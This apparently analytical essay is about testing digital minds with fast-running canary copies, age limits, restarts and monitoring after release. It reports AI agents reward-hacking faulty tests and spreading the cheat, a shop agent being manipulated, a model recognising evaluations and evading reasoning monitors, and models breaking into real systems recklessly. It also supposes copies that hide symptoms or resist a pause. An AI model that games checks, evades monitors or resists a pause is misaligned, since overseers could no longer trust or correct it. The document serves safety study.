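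Earlier trials had been too short. According to the review *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, 67 patients had taken the drug for two to four weeks without signs of liver damage. Four of them died within six months of treatment, three of liver disease and one of pancreatitis, and a later re-examination suggested the drug might have been responsible. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that encouraging results from a short trial had created enthusiasm for a longer one.

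The animal tests were longer and used far higher doses. Mice took 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily for 90 days without significant damage. The patients' highest daily dose was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, so the mice received about 200 times as much in total, relative to body weight, as a patient would in 13 weeks. Rats tolerated 500 milligrams a day for 30 days. In a study after the human trial, rats took about 2,000 times the highest human dose for ten weeks, and their standard liver tests stayed normal.

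Raising the dose did not help because the drug could not reach its target in rodents. Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. In people, a transporter protein lets the drug into the mitochondria. *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)* (2022) reports that rodent mitochondria lack this transporter. Xu and colleagues say only that some evidence supports this explanation. The explanation also does not account for the lack of damage in dogs and monkeys, although the monkeys took the drug for only 30 days.

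Xu and colleagues then tested the drug on mice whose livers were mostly human cells. At 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, these mice were lethargic by the third day, while ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. At 2.5 milligrams, ten times the highest human dose, blood tests showed liver damage within 14 days. High doses could speed up the test once the animals had human liver cells. But time still mattered, since in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* (2020), human liver cells in a dish showed the damage only after two weeks of exposure.

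A canary copy that runs the same program as the population avoids this problem. But if the operator made the canary faster by leaving out slow hormones, and the fault works through those hormones, the canary could live for a thousand subjective years without showing it.

The NIH panel that reviewed the deaths considered them unavoidable and blamed a "new and unique form of delayed drug toxicity", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The US Food and Drug Administration disagreed in part. It had warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting rules, and that following those rules might have led to more caution.

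According to the Institute of Medicine, doctors told the remaining patients to stop taking the drug as soon as the first one entered hospital with liver failure. Six more still became severely ill over the next few weeks because they had already taken too much. Patients who had taken no more than 200 milligrams in total showed no damage, while those whose livers failed had taken between 551 and 1,753 milligrams.

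The same delay would shorten the warning from a canary. If a fault becomes irreversible at *D* subjective years but is visible only at *L*, the operator has to act before the population reaches *D*. The useful warning time is then

*W* = *D*/*v* − *L*/*s*,

where *v* is the population's speed factor and *s* is the canary's. With a canary at 100, a population at 50 and a fault that appears at thirty, the earlier formula gave 110 days. If the harm is already irreversible at twenty, only 37 days remain. If it is irreversible at fifteen, the canary fails on the day the population passes the point of no return.

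## What a faster canary cannot learn about the outside world

Speeding up a canary copy does not speed up the people and events around it. At speed factor 100, a reply that takes an hour feels to the canary like a wait of just over four days. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* notes that to people living 365 times faster than the rest of the world, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes. Even if reciprocity holds exactly, so that the mind ages as it would at human speed, a fast canary cannot have all the experiences that slower copies will have.

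### Waiting for the world

A canary that lives thirty subjective years in 110 days sees only 110 days of news, while a population at human speed will live through thirty years of laws, inventions and scams that do not exist yet.

The canary would also struggle to talk with people. At speed factor 100, a sentence that takes a person five seconds to say lasts more than eight minutes for the canary. The canary could get plenty of conversation by talking to a hundred people at once, turning to each as they finished a sentence, but this would be a very different job from the population's.

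The canary could instead slow down to human speed for each conversation and speed up again afterwards. If it spends a fraction *f* of its subjective life at human speed and the rest at speed factor *s*, its overall speed factor is

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose the job involves forty ten-minute conversations a day on 250 days a year. These conversations take up 19 per cent of the canary's life. With *s* = 100, its overall speed factor is only about 5, and thirty subjective years take about six calendar years. The trial would take at least 5.7 calendar years however fast the canary ran between conversations.

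A six-year trial would still give 24 years of warning to a population that always runs at human speed. But a faster population with the same job would also have to slow down for its callers. If it ran at 50 times human speed between conversations, it would reach the age of thirty only about three months after the canary.

To finish the trial sooner, the operator has to run it without contact with the outside world. They can keep the canary by itself, give it companions who run at the same speed, or build a simulated world for it.

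### Isolation

Isolation takes the fewest resources of these options, but it can harm a healthy mind. The best evidence comes from Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars in which six healthy men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, tracked the men's sleep with wrist monitors and gave them weekly questionnaires and attention tests.

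Only two of the six crew members showed neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, though they were usually too slight to count as even mild depression. Another developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, averaged about six and a half hours of sleep, and made 64 per cent of the crew's lapses on the attention test. The other two lost their normal sleep pattern. One lived on a cycle of about 25 hours, and the other split his sleep between nights and daytime naps.

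The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another. Messages to and from mission control were delayed for most of the mission, as they would be on a real flight. A signal takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a crew there might wait 44 minutes for an answer. A canary running at speed factor 100 would wait about 44 minutes of its own time for an examiner who replied in 26 seconds.

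Mars-500 was a mild test compared with what a canary might face. The men had one another for company, and thirty years is 21 times as long as their mission. But there were only six of them, and the study had no comparison group living normally outside, so some of the distress may have had other causes. NASA's simulations are also small. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes four volunteers who spent over a year without windows or live calls to their families. They came out on 31 October 2026, according to *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* (Whitt, 2026).

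It is unclear how long a trial must be to reveal the effects of isolation. Basner and colleagues found that most of the men's reactions appeared early and then persisted, which suggests that a much shorter trial could identify vulnerable people. But the insomnia worsened over time, and depressive symptoms were more common in the second half. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that a 105-day pilot with a different crew had no effect on stress levels or sleep patterns. In the 520-day mission, the men's blood sugar rose late in the first year, and they later became moderately resistant to insulin, probably partly because of the isolation.

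Examiners could easily mistake this kind of harm for a fault in the template. Suppose isolation alone gives a mind a 5 per cent yearly risk of breaking down, and the template also has a fault that appears at thirty. Only 21 per cent of isolated canaries would reach thirty in good health. The examiners might reject the template because of early breakdowns that the trial itself had caused. Or they might correctly blame isolation for those breakdowns but then mistakenly blame it for the ones at thirty too.

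Examiners can separate the causes by isolating copies of an unrelated template too. If both templates break down at similar ages, isolation is the more likely cause. Examiners can also give companions to a branch of the failing canary and see whether it recovers. If it stays ill, isolation could still be the cause, because the harm may outlast the isolation. According to the review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, the Mars-500 crew still took longer than normal to fall asleep after leaving the facility. The examiners should therefore also give companions to branches started from states saved before the decline began.

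### Companions at the same speed

Companions would make the canary's life more normal, and for some jobs they might be nearly all it needs. Hanson expects many emulated workers to belong to teams whose members start together, retire together and mostly socialise with one another. The operator could run a whole team of this kind as the canary.

For other jobs, a small closed group is a poor substitute for society. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* warns that isolated groups are prone to groupthink because they have no outsider to tell them their approach is wrong. A group that spent thirty subjective years together might develop beliefs and habits that the wider population never would.

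Companions from the same template could make this worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. Anthropic later gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, based on the same model. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic also found that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots and authorised lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. If a canary and its companions developed similar behaviour, the examiners would not know whether copies that spent their days with ordinary people would do the same.

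### Faults that need other minds

Some faults appear only when agents interact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

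Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, where an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

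A lone canary could not show this kind of imitation at any age, because it would have nobody to imitate. It might still reveal a willingness to cheat in other ways. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A lone canary would reveal that weakness only if its examiners happened to tell it something similar.

Even a canary with companions might never see a cheat to copy. Suppose each mind independently invents one every 1,000 subjective years on average. A group of five would have only a 14 per cent chance of producing one in thirty subjective years, while a population of a billion at human speed would produce about a million every year. Each cheat could also spread further in the larger population. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network.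 When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across all the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

Examiners could plant a cheat among the canary's companions, as Vaid did in most of the experiments, but the result depends on how convincing the cheat is. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Examiners who wrote the cheat themselves might therefore conclude that the template was much harder to corrupt than it is.

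The companions' reactions matter too. When the honest agents in the networks warned others about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent, rather than 30 per cent, after three rounds. Punishing the cheat was less effective than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

These results come from one kind of programming task, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The habit also faded when a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A mind that learns from experience might keep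 such a habit for much longer, though that is an inference.

Cheating has also spread without a planted example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to fool the program that checked its group's mathematical proofs. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Such incidents do not show how strongly agents are influenced by seeing others cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents shared exploits on a message board, and notes that those who found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because he chose which agents saw the cheat.

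### A simulated shop and a real one

A simulated world that resembled the real one closely enough could give the canary a varied life at any speed. AI agents that run shops offer a rough comparison. Andon Labs, which created the simulated business in *Vending-Bench*, has also put agents in charge of real businesses.

Slides published by AI Engineer (2026) show that the simulation consists largely of imitation emails and purchases. AI models play the customers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claudius, then running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system, while people did the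 physical work.

The customers immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and one joking request for a tungsten cube started a fashion for metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss. Anthropic reports that an employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told PYMNTS that contact with human customers was the main reason the agent did worse than in the simulation.

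Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and discussed restocking with an imaginary employee of Andon Labs. It then said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Agents in *Vending-Bench* had already lost touch with the facts in similar ways, so the simulation gave some warning of this kind of confusion, but much less of people who would spend months trying to trick Claudius for fun.

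In the second phase, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, but staff found new weaknesses. Claudius and its manager were ready to fix the price of a large January onion delivery until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a man called Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

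Eventually the staff grew tired of testing the shop, so Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Months of real customers had not revealed every way the shop could fail, partly because the same people kept using it.

Agents that ran larger businesses had new problems. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes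 ordered bread too late for the day's sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent at the company's San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

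A good simulation could reproduce the forgetting, but it could show what happened to the eggs only if its makers had thought about what that oven does to an egg.

Nobody has run the same model in matching simulated and real businesses to measure how much the results differ. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. The café uses a different model, sells different things and has to pay staff, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much of the difference comes from the simulation.

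### Events that the simulator lacks

A simulator contains only the events its makers put in, and combinations of them, so a trial provides no direct evidence about other events, however long the canary lives there. If 3,000 subjective years pass without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one failure per 1,000 years for the risk from events in the simulator. The risk from events it leaves out could be a hundred times higher.

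Operators can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much a simulator leaves out, based on the number of incidents that have occurred exactly once. Suppose an operator has recorded 1,000 incidents involving working copies, and fifty of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. If the operator builds a simulator from this record and a copy meets twenty incidents a year, about thirty of the 600 incidents in its first thirty years will be of kinds that the simulator lacks. This estimate assumes that the world does not change. The world would change over thirty calendar years, so the true number would probably be higher.

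Test makers can add new events as they learn of them. Futurism reports that Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench 2* to be more lifelike than the first version. But adding an event improves only later trials, and someone has to encounter the event in the real world first.

Simulating people is especially difficult. Hanson expects that filling virtual worlds with intelligent characters will usually be too expensive, since a character who behaves like a person may need about as much computing power as a digital mind. But a trial has a larger budget than a leisure world. If the canary talks to one person at a time and the operator runs characters only when needed, they would at most double the computing power the trial needs. The operator would still need many different minds to play the characters, including some who would try to cheat the canary as eagerly as Anthropic's staff did.

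Testers could also age the canary in a simulated world and then let some branches live in the real one at human speed. A month of real work at the age of thirty would show how an old mind deals with real customers, but it would take a calendar month. The branch might also struggle because it had spent thirty years somewhere else. Testing a younger branch from the same simulated world in the same way would help to show whether age or the move caused any problems.

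### Minds that recognise a trial

A canary that can contact the outside world will soon work out that it is running fast, because every reply will seem slow. In a simulated world it might take longer, but a trial of thirty subjective years gives it plenty of time to notice mistakes in the simulation. If it had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a decisive clue, it would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one by the end of the trial.

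Current AI models already show signs of recognising tests. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 Astra model, it found more signs than before that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (OpenAI's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

A mind that recognises a trial may behave better than usual, as Hanson expects of emulated workers in suspicious situations. Suppose a faulty template would steal if it believed nobody was watching. The operator gives ten canaries a staged opportunity to steal, and each has a 90 per cent chance of realising it is a test. If they notice independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will steal. If they all rely on the same clue, and so either all notice it or all miss it, the chance is only 10 per cent. Copies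 of one mind would probably notice many of the same clues.

Recognising a simulation can also make behaviour worse, because actions in it seem harmless. The models in the August competition lied and broke agreements, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew the competition was simulated. If so, their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would run a real shop.

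The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, can be more dangerous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

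Staged tests might lead copies of the tested template to mistake real events for tests after release, especially when the events are very rare in real life. Suppose examiners stage 300 opportunities to seize control of a power station, and a real one comes up once. A copy that knew these numbers and could not tell the cases apart should put the probability that it is in a test at 300 in 301. The odds are reversed for common events. If the examiners stage 300 bereavements while a million working copies lose a friend, a bereaved copy has little reason to doubt that its loss is real.

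Deceiving a canary can also disturb the result, as may have happened with Claudius. Before it claimed to be human, Claudius had discovered that parts of its situation were not as described. For instance, it had been told that it was using email, but its messages went through the office chat system. Anthropic does not know whether this discovery contributed to the episode. If a canary broke down after discovering that its friends and career were staged, the examiners would have learned little about copies whose lives were real.

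The operator could avoid this by telling the canary the truth, which informed consent would require anyway. Knowing about a trial would not stop a memory from filling up or an emulation error from growing. It would mainly spoil tests that depend on what the mind chooses to do or report. The men in Mars-500 knew they had never left Moscow, and one of them still developed severe insomnia. Basner and colleagues note that the man who reported depression had scored lowest on a pre-mission test of the tendency to present oneself favourably, so some of the others may have hidden their symptoms.

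Examiners should therefore trust a good result on a test of ability more than good behaviour. A canary that knows it is on trial can refuse a bribe it would otherwise take, but it can't exceed its actual ability at a task such as learning a language.

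## Age limits, restarts and watching after release

Some faults will get past every trial, because the canary copies were too young to show them or never encountered the event that triggers them. After releasing a template, an operator can still limit the damage by controlling how old the copies get and watching for the first failures. Engineers already do this with aircraft and long-running software. Nobody has tried it with copied minds, so what follows about them is an inference.

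### Age limits

The operator could bar any copy from running past a fixed fraction of the age a healthy canary has reached, with age measured in subjective years since each started from the template. US aviation has had a rule of this kind since 1998 because of metal fatigue. Repeated flights can start small cracks in many parts of an aircraft at once. Inspectors cannot reliably find these cracks at first, but together the cracks can weaken the whole structure. According to the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), this is certain to happen to any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention.

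Manufacturers therefore put a full-size airframe in a test rig and simulate repeated flights. They may sell a new model before the test ends, but no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has completed, so the limit rises as the test continues. The rule was still in force in 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copies of *Title 14* and *Appendix H to Part 25*. The FAA also expects the test to cover at least one year of safe operation before approving a model. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), which introduced the rule, assumes 1,600 flights a year, so the first year would require 3,200 simulated flights.

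When the test is complete, a permanent limit replaces the temporary one. The FAA's *WFD Final Rule* prohibits airlines from flying an aircraft past this limit unless the agency approves an extension. The FAA advises testing for at least twice the permanent limit, or three times if the manufacturer wants to avoid compulsory modifications. Engineers treat the life of the one tested airframe as the average, so they must allow for aircraft that crack much sooner. In 1998 the FAA conceded that even two lifetimes of testing cannot ensure an aircraft stays free of widespread cracking.

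The Comet shows how much an age limit depends on which airframe is tested. The strengthened fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles, so the half rule would have set the limit at 8,000 flights, but the two aircraft broke up after 1,290 and 900. The ordinary Comet in the water tank lasted 3,060 cycles, which would have given a limit of 1,530, still too late for both aircraft. A limit of one third of those cycles, or 1,020 flights, would have grounded the first aircraft in time but not the second.

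Suppose the age limit for the other copies of a mind is half the canary's age. A canary running at 100 times human speed reaches thirty in 110 days, which raises the limit to fifteen. Copies that started on the same day at human speed are then less than four months old. If the canary breaks down at thirty, the limit stays at fifteen, and the operator has about 14.7 years to find a remedy before the oldest copies reach that age.

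Copies that run at more than half the canary's speed can reach the age limit. If they started at the same time as the canary and ran at speed factor 60, they would be older than half its age from the first day, so the operator would have to slow them to 50 or start the canary earlier. If the canary started one calendar year before them, they would reach the limit after five years, when they would be 300 years old and the canary 600.

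An age limit of half the canary's age at failure may still be too high. In the earlier Weibull example, with *c* = 30 and *k* = 5, a single canary has an even chance of failing by about 28 years. If it fails at that age, the limit is 14 years, and about 2 per cent of copies will fail before they reach it, which is more than 20 million in a population of a billion. With ten independent canaries, the first failure typically comes at about 17.6 years. The limit is then 8.8 years, and about 0.2 per cent of copies will fail before they reach it. The operator loses about a tenth as many copies but has to stop the rest about five years sooner.

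An age limit does not reduce failures if the hazard rate is constant, because an old copy is no more likely to fail than the young one that replaces it. If the fault instead appears abruptly at age forty, a limit of twenty years prevents every failure, but each copy loses twenty healthy years.

Those years matter to the copies as well as to the operator. A healthy copy fourteen subjective years old may have friends and unfinished work, and it would have to stop because a different copy fell ill. The operator could pause it, store its state and wake it if a remedy is found, but its friends would live on without it in the meantime. The limit might also change how copies behave, so a canary that never expected to stop is weak evidence about a copy that knows it has six months left.

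### Restarting before the failure

An operator who stops an ageing copy could start a young one to take over its work. Software engineers do something similar with programs that deteriorate as they run. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, preferably when it is least busy. Rebooting a Patriot battery, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have served the same purpose.

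A planned restart interrupts the work, but usually costs less than an unexpected failure. Let *a* be the cost of a planned restart and *b* the cost of a failure, including the restart that follows. The operator restarts each copy at age *T* unless it fails first. If *R*(*T*) is the chance that a copy reaches age *T* without failing, the average cost per year is

[*b*(1 − *R*(*T*)) + *aR*(*T*)] / *M*(*T*).

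*M*(*T*) is the average time until the copy fails or reaches *T*, which equals the area under *R* from zero to *T*. The numerator is therefore the average cost of one cycle, and the denominator is its average length. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same formula to plan the replacement of computers in space.

The next table applies it to the Weibull fault, assuming that a failure costs fifty times as much as a planned restart. Costs are measured in planned restarts.

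| Age at restart | Chance of failing first | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 24 million | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 10.4 years | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| 20 years | 12% | 0.36 |
| No planned restart | 100% | 1.82 |

The cheapest restart interval is about 10.4 years. Restarting every year prevents nearly all failures but costs eight times as much. If a failure cost a thousand times as much as a restart, the cheapest interval would fall to about 5.7 years.

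Scheduled restarts help only if the risk of failure rises with age. In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi modelled a program that first enters a vulnerable state and may then fail. If the failure rate in that state is constant or falling, the cheapest policy is either to restart the program as soon as it becomes vulnerable or never to schedule a restart. A mind that fails only when it meets a rare trigger would gain nothing from restarts, since it would be just as vulnerable afterwards.

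To choose a restart interval, the operator also needs to know roughly when copies fail, which accelerated tests can help estimate. In *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2014) ran new tests on their leaking online bookshop and predicted an average life of 88 days at the normal leak rate, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 125 days. Assuming that a failure costs fifteen times as much as a planned restart, they calculated that the best interval was between 43 and 96 days. But in their earlier tests, two standard curves had predicted average lives of 24 and 10 days. If either is right, a restart after 43 days would usually come too late.

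Restarts can also cause failures. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2015) considers a computer that transfers its urgent tasks to a backup while it restarts and takes them back afterwards. Each transfer crosses a network and might fail. Suppose minds with the Weibull fault were restarted this way, and one transfer in a thousand went badly wrong. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5.6 per cent with yearly restarts, 1 per cent with a restart every six years and 6 per cent with one every fifteen.

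### What a restarted mind loses

Restarting a mind from its template erases every memory and skill the copy has gained, whereas a web server loses little of value in a restart because the pages it serves are stored elsewhere. If a new copy needs two years to learn its job, a restart every 10.4 years means copies spend about 19 per cent of their lives in training.

Written notes from the old copy would shorten the training, though they would probably pass on facts better than skills. They could also pass on problems. In Vaid's experiments, agents that received only notes from another agent cheated slightly more often if the agent that wrote them had seen a cheat accepted.

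The operator could preserve more experience by restoring a later saved state, but that state already contains some of the damage. Engineers face the same problem when maintenance only partly renews a machine. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) models repairs that make a machine a fixed number of years younger or reduce its age by a fixed proportion. If the operator let a copy with the Weibull fault live to twenty and then always returned it to its state at ten, it would have a 12 per cent chance of failing in each ten-year cycle. A copy that returned to the template every ten years would have a 0.4 per cent chance.

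Removing the damage while keeping the memories would be better. Chen's remedy for AI agents does roughly this by putting a lost rule back into the history. In a brain emulation, however, the damage and the memories may lie in the same connections, and nobody knows how to separate them.

Restarting a copy does not repair the template. Trivedi notes that rejuvenation cleans a program's surroundings but leaves its bugs in place. The restarted program will most likely work again because the accumulated errors are gone, but the same bugs can cause new ones. If every copy breaks down at age forty, restarts at age ten will keep the fault from appearing while they continue. If the operator later skips a few restarts, perhaps because the copies have seemed healthy for a century, the copies will still break down at forty. The operator could guard against this by letting a few canaries run without restarts.

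Whether a restart harms the mind depends partly on what one thinks survives it. On one view, the copy continues but has forgotten ten years; on another, a person with ten years of life has ended and a younger one has taken over the job. Hanson expects ems to accept losing a working day, but that is little reason to think they would accept losing a decade. His forecast on Overcoming Bias, that fresh scans of young humans would replace ems after a few subjective centuries, raises the same question over a longer life. Storing the old state would at least allow the restart to be reversed, and the operator should ask for consent before making the copy, when the mind has least to lose by refusing.

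### Staggered ages

If a billion copies start on the same day, run at human speed and share a failure threshold at age forty, they all fail on the same day. If the operator instead spreads their starts evenly over ten years, the first copies still fail at forty, but only about 274,000 fail each day. An operator who needs thirty days to recognise the fault and pause the rest would lose about 8 million copies, or 0.8 per cent. With the starts spread over one year, the operator would lose 8 per cent in the same thirty days.

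The same approach could have protected the Boeing 787. If an airline had started the four generator control units a day apart, their counters would also have overflowed a day apart, and the first loss of power would have been a warning.

Staggering protects a fast population even better, because the gaps between starting dates are in calendar time. At speed factor 1,000, copies reach forty in about fifteen days. If the operator spreads the starts over a year, only 4 per cent of the planned copies will exist when the first ones fail, so the first group in effect serves as canaries and the operator can cancel the rest.

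The main drawback is delay. Spreading a billion starts over ten years delays the average copy's work by five years, a loss of 5 billion copy-years. The operator could avoid the wait by starting copies from states saved at different points in the first ten years of a canary's life, so that their ages range from zero to ten on the first day. The oldest copies would then reach a threshold at age forty after only thirty years. All but the youngest would also share part of the canary's past, including any damage it suffered.

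Staggering start dates adds little for a fault that already appears at widely different ages in different copies, like the Weibull fault. The operator would see early failures long before most of the copies failed, even if every copy had started on the same day.

Staggering does not protect against an external trigger. A program installed in 1970 and one installed in December 1999 both reached 1 January 2000 at the same moment. If a date or a widely reported event sets off a fault in the template, a copy's age makes no difference. Staggering also cannot contain a habit that copies learn from one another, like the cheating in Vaid's experiments, because an old copy can pass it to a young one as soon as they work together.

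Planned restarts also need staggering, because if every copy restarts at the same time, none are left to do the work. Guo and colleagues assume that the backup computer restarts while the main one is healthy, so that the backup has always been recently restarted when it has to take over.

### Watching the released copies

Medicine relies on monitoring drugs after approval because its trials are small. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. When a million people take the drug, about a hundred will have the side effect, and somebody may notice a pattern.

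Doctors discovered the danger of DES in this way, but only 24 years after the FDA approved it for preventing miscarriage. They could then protect later pregnancies by no longer prescribing it. Daughters already born had been exposed, and doctors could only examine them for early signs of cancer.

Late discoveries are easier to act on in aircraft, because airlines can ground and repair them. For its 1998 rule, the FAA reviewed accidents between 1974 and 1989 and found that structural failures had led to at least five fleet-wide inspections. Inspectors examined about 900 aircraft and found fatigue cracks in at least 72, or 8 per cent. The original tests and ordinary maintenance had missed those cracks.

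Each inspection took at least 20 hours of labour and kept an aircraft out of service for about a day. The FAA assumed that an airline lost $40,000 in revenue per aircraft per day, so inspecting 900 aircraft would have cost airlines about $36 million in lost revenue, before any repairs. The agency put the cost of a full fatigue test for a 162-seat model at $87.5 million, and the cost of one crash with no survivors at about $346 million. The FAA said testing provided indispensable but incomplete information, and one supporter of the rule wanted inspections of the fleet as well.

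A billion copies would reveal faults too rare for any practical canary trial to find. If a fault struck one copy in a million each year, there would be about 1,000 cases a year among the billion copies, but canaries would need to run for three million subjective years in total to have a 95 per cent chance of showing even one.

Those cases could still be hard to recognise. If one copy in a thousand breaks down each year for other reasons, there will be a million ordinary breakdowns a year, give or take about 1,000 by chance. An extra 1,000 a year would take about nine years to stand out clearly from the total. But if the fault causes a symptom that is otherwise almost unknown, examiners could notice it within days. The DES cancers came to light partly because doctors had hardly ever seen such tumours in young women. Examiners would therefore need to record the symptoms of each breakdown, along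 with the copy's age, work and recent experiences.

Discovering a failure early is of little use if the operator cannot stop the other copies. An operator that has sold copies to thousands of employers may have no way to pause them unless it arranges one before release. If investigators at human speed take thirty days to reach a decision, copies at speed factor 1,000 will have lived another 82 years. To stop copies this fast in time, the operator would need either a rule that pauses them automatically after a certain number of similar failures or investigators who run just as fast.

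Pausing a billion copies for one day over a false alarm would lose about 2.7 million copy-years of work, and some of those copies might be running hospitals. If the copies' ages were staggered, the operator could first pause those closest to the age at which the others failed and let the young ones continue. Even that might fail if the fault had changed what the copies wanted, since they might hide their symptoms or resist the pause.

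Restoring the copies requires saved states from before the damage began. If a fault starts ten subjective years before anyone can see it, an operator who keeps only the last five years of saved states will find the fault in all of them. Saving one state a year for each copy, and keeping it for at least as long as the slowest fault takes to appear, would be safer, but nobody knows that period in advance. A pause alone may come too late, as stopping fialuridine did for the patients who fell ill afterwards. Pausing would at least halt a process that runs inside the emulation, which isn't possible in a human body, but the damage would still be there when the copy resumed.

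Lifelong observation also burdens the minds. Examiners who can read a copy's internal state would know more about it than any employer or doctor knows about a person, and an employer could use that knowledge to punish disloyal thoughts. Giving the records to an independent clinic that reports only signs of illness would offer some protection. Copies might then have less reason to hide early symptoms, especially if they knew that reporting one would lead to treatment rather than deletion.
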